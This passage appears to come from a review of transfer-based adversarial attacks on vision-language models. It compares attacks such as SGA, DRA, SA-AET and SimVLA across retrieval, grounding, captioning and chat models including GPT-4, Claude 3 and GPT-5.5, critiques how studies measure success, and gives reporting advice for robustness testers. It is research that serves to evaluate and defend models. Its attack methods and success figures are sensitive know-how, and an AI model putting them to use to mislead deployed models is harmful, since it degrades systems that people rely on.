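The optimiser also affects how well the attack transfers. Future-aware momentum raised success by 23 points on ViT-L/14, but by only 7 on ALBEF and 4 on TCL. In the main results, success on the source model was about 91% with or without it, although the ablation lists 99.05% for the full attack where the main results list 90.55%. The gain was therefore largest within the CLIP family, which fits the idea that an attacker can exploit only weaknesses that the source and target models share.

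### Larger perturbations

DRA also transfers better than SGA at larger budgets, but estimates of its advantage vary. Gao and colleagues found a gain of 9.6 points in text retrieval from ALBEF to CLIP-ViT at 8/255, while Ren and colleagues found only 1.9, mostly because the two groups' results for SGA differ. Tao and colleagues' results for the original attacks give a gain of 8.6 points, close to Gao and colleagues' figure, but these two groups may have used the same code.

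The gain also seems to be smaller at 2/255. Averaged over all twelve transfers between the standard models, DRA led in text retrieval by 6.9 points in Gao and colleagues' tests at 8/255 and by 2.6 points in Ren and colleagues' tests at 2/255. In the 2/255 tests, DRA and SGA tied on transfers from both CLIP models to TCL.

Ren and colleagues compared four attacks at three budgets. The table gives text retrieval success at R@1 from ALBEF to CLIP-ViT.

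| Attack | 2/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGA | 32.39% | 42.94% | 46.99% |
| DRA | 36.69% | 44.79% | 57.06% |
| SA-AET | 37.81% | 55.21% | 71.25% |
| SimVLA | 52.52% | 63.31% | 72.15% |

SimVLA leads SA-AET by 15 points at the smallest budget but by less than 1 at the largest. SimVLA's main strength is choosing a better word, which matters most when the attacker can barely change the image. With a larger budget, SA-AET's changes to the image attack matter more. Findings about word choice at 2/255 may therefore not hold for attacks at 16/255.

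Allowing SimVLA to replace two words instead of one raised its success more than quadrupling the pixel budget did. At a pixel budget of 2/255, the second word raised success from 52.52% to 69.33%. With five words, success reached 93.87%, but a caption with five replaced words may have little to do with the photograph.

### Grounding, entailment and captioning

Researchers also test adversarial examples made for retrieval on other tasks. Shen and colleagues used examples computed on the retrieval version of ALBEF to attack a version trained for visual grounding, the task of locating the object that a phrase describes. The attacked model's average score over three test sets fell from 56.87 to 46.43 with SA-AET, 44.29 with SimVLA and 42.10 with RAO. Their SA-AET scores are identical to those of Jia and colleagues, whose standard perturbation budget was 8/255 rather than 2/255, so the comparison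 may understate RAO's lead.

With CLIP models as the source, SGA, DRA and SA-AET have almost the same success rates. When Ren and colleagues used them against ALBEF's grounding version, the rates were within 0.6 points of one another on every test set. In visual entailment, where a model judges whether a picture supports a sentence, the three attacks succeeded 32.70% to 33.17% of the time when transferred from CLIP-ViT to ALBEF, while SimVLA succeeded 38.97% of the time.

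The entailment rates are hard to interpret because Ren and colleagues count any change of answer as a success, even though changing a word can change the correct answer.

Captioning avoids this problem because the model receives only the picture. Shen and colleagues used ALBEF to alter pictures, then captioned them with BLIP. They scored the captions with CIDEr, which measures how closely a caption matches human ones, so a lower score means a stronger attack.

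| Attack | CIDEr |
|---|---|
| None | 133.02 |
| SGA | 115.45 |
| SimVLA | 114.04 |
| DRA | 111.30 |
| SA-AET | 107.65 |
| RAO | 104.58 |
| SADCA | 104.30 |

SimVLA does much better than DRA and SA-AET in retrieval but worse than both here. Its advantage in retrieval therefore seems to come mainly from its captions, and its pictures transfer less well than theirs.

The gap between attacks in captioning also grows with the perturbation budget. In tests by Jia and colleagues at 8/255, SGA lowered BLIP's captioning score from 133.3 to 91.4, while SA-AET lowered it to 65.7.

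### Adversarially trained models and text defences

TeCoA and FARE are versions of CLIP trained to resist altered pictures. Ren and colleagues attacked both with examples computed on ALBEF. The table gives text retrieval results at R@1.

| Attack | TeCoA | FARE |
|---|---|---|
| SGA | 58.00% | 41.60% |
| DRA | 53.70% | 38.20% |
| SA-AET | 53.10% | 38.60% |
| SimVLA | 64.60% | 52.20% |

These rates are higher than the 32.39% that SGA achieved on ordinary CLIP-ViT, but they probably include mistakes that the robust models make on clean inputs, so they may not mean that robust models are easier to attack. Every text retrieval rate for TeCoA and FARE is a multiple of 0.1, and every image retrieval rate is a multiple of 0.02, as one would expect if the calculation included all 1,000 photographs and 5,000 captions rather than only those the model originally matched correctly. Adversarial training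 usually lowers accuracy on clean inputs, so these mistakes could make up a large share of the successes counted.

Including them would not change the order of the attacks on each model. SGA still beats DRA by 3 to 4 points, whereas DRA beats SGA on ordinary CLIP. The altered words probably account for most of the attacks' success, since both models resist pixel changes, but no test uses the altered captions alone.

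Ren and colleagues also tested defences that assume the defender knows which word the attacker changed. Replacing that word with a random string or deleting it lowered SGA's attack success in text retrieval on CLIP-ViT by only 2 to 5 points. Most of the attack's success therefore seems to come from removing an important word from the caption rather than from the word that replaces it.

### Chat models

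The ranking of SGA and DRA also changes in tests on chat models that accept images. In the table, the first two rows are results from Jia and colleagues, and the rest are from Ren and colleagues. Both groups used ALBEF as the source model.

| Chat model | SGA | DRA | SA-AET | SimVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 6% | 16% | 18% | – |
| Claude 3 | 18% | 22% | 24% | – |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 66.60% | 51.12% | 51.38% | 70.58% |
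| LLaVA-Mistral-7B | 91.08% | 90.14% | 90.20% | 94.12% |
| GPT-5-mini | 47.44% | 22.86% | 22.66% | 49.53% |
| GPT-5.5 | 41.03% | 19.57% | 19.24% | 45.16% |

The two groups measured different things. Jia and colleagues gave the chat model only the altered picture and asked for a description of up to 50 words. They then used CLIP to rank this description and 100 unrelated texts by their similarity to the picture, and counted the attack as a success if the description did not rank first. Their method follows an earlier test by Gao and colleagues.

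Ren and colleagues gave the model the altered picture and the altered caption and asked whether they matched. They counted every "mismatch" as a successful attack, even though they had told the model to answer "mismatch" when a main object or key attribute was clearly absent. "Mismatch" is the correct answer when the altered caption no longer describes its photograph.

Their results with the chat models probably depend mostly on the altered captions. Jia and colleagues altered only the pictures and misled GPT-4 at most 18% of the time, even with 100 steps and a perturbation budget of 16/255, compared with the standard 2/255 here. SGA's higher rate could therefore mean that its captions describe the photographs less accurately than DRA's, not that its pictures transfer better. Asking the chat models about the altered captions with clean pictures would test this.

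The samples also differ in size. Jia and colleagues used 100 photographs, so DRA's lead over SGA is ten photographs on GPT-4 and four on Claude 3. The lead on Claude 3 could easily be chance. Ren and colleagues used 5,000 picture-caption pairs for most models and 1,000 for GPT-5.5. SGA's 21-point lead on GPT-5.5 is unlikely to be chance, even though several pairs share each photograph and so are not independent.

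Jia and colleagues also report a 0% success rate for unaltered pictures, so their method produced no false successes on the clean sample. Ren and colleagues did not subtract errors on clean pairs. All four attacks have success rates above 90% on LLaVA-Mistral-7B, which could mean that this model often answers "mismatch" even for clean pairs. Subtracting the same clean error rate from each attack would lower these figures but leave SGA ahead of DRA.

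The two sets of results are therefore compatible. DRA's images may transfer better when large perturbations are allowed, while SGA's captions may more often produce a mismatch. Neither test shows which complete attack overfits less.

### What a robustness tester should report

Overfitting is easiest to see when a tester reports white-box and black-box success from the same run at several step counts. White-box success often reaches 100% early, so the tester should also report the similarity between the altered picture and caption on the source model.

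The tester should report results for the altered picture with the clean caption, the altered caption with the clean picture, and the altered picture and caption together. Deleting the word instead of replacing it would be a useful control. The tester could also check whether each altered caption still describes its picture. Without these checks, a tester can mistake a correct response to a false caption for evidence that an attack transfers.

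Testers should report each result with the error rate on clean inputs, measured with the same question and scoring rule. They should include both R@1 and R@10. They should also repeat the test at several pixel budgets, because an attack's advantage can depend on the budget, as SimVLA's lead over SA-AET does.

Repeating the attack with several random seeds, instead of the single seed that Ren and colleagues used, would show how much of a small difference is due to chance.

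A tester with access to the target's internals can also tell whether an attack did little damage because it transferred poorly or because the target is robust. Jia and colleagues divide the loss that a transferred attack causes on the target by the loss from an attack computed directly on that target. A ratio near 1 means the transferred attack does almost as much damage as one made for the target. A low ratio means the target is more vulnerable than the transferred attack suggests.

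Using several source models matters most when estimating how vulnerable a particular model is. In the RAO results, a tester attacking ALBEF would measure an attack success rate on text retrieval of 25.23% using only CLIP-CNN as the source, but 69.13% using TCL. The tester should report the rate for each source separately and treat the highest as a minimum estimate of the model's vulnerability, since another source or a better attack could raise it.
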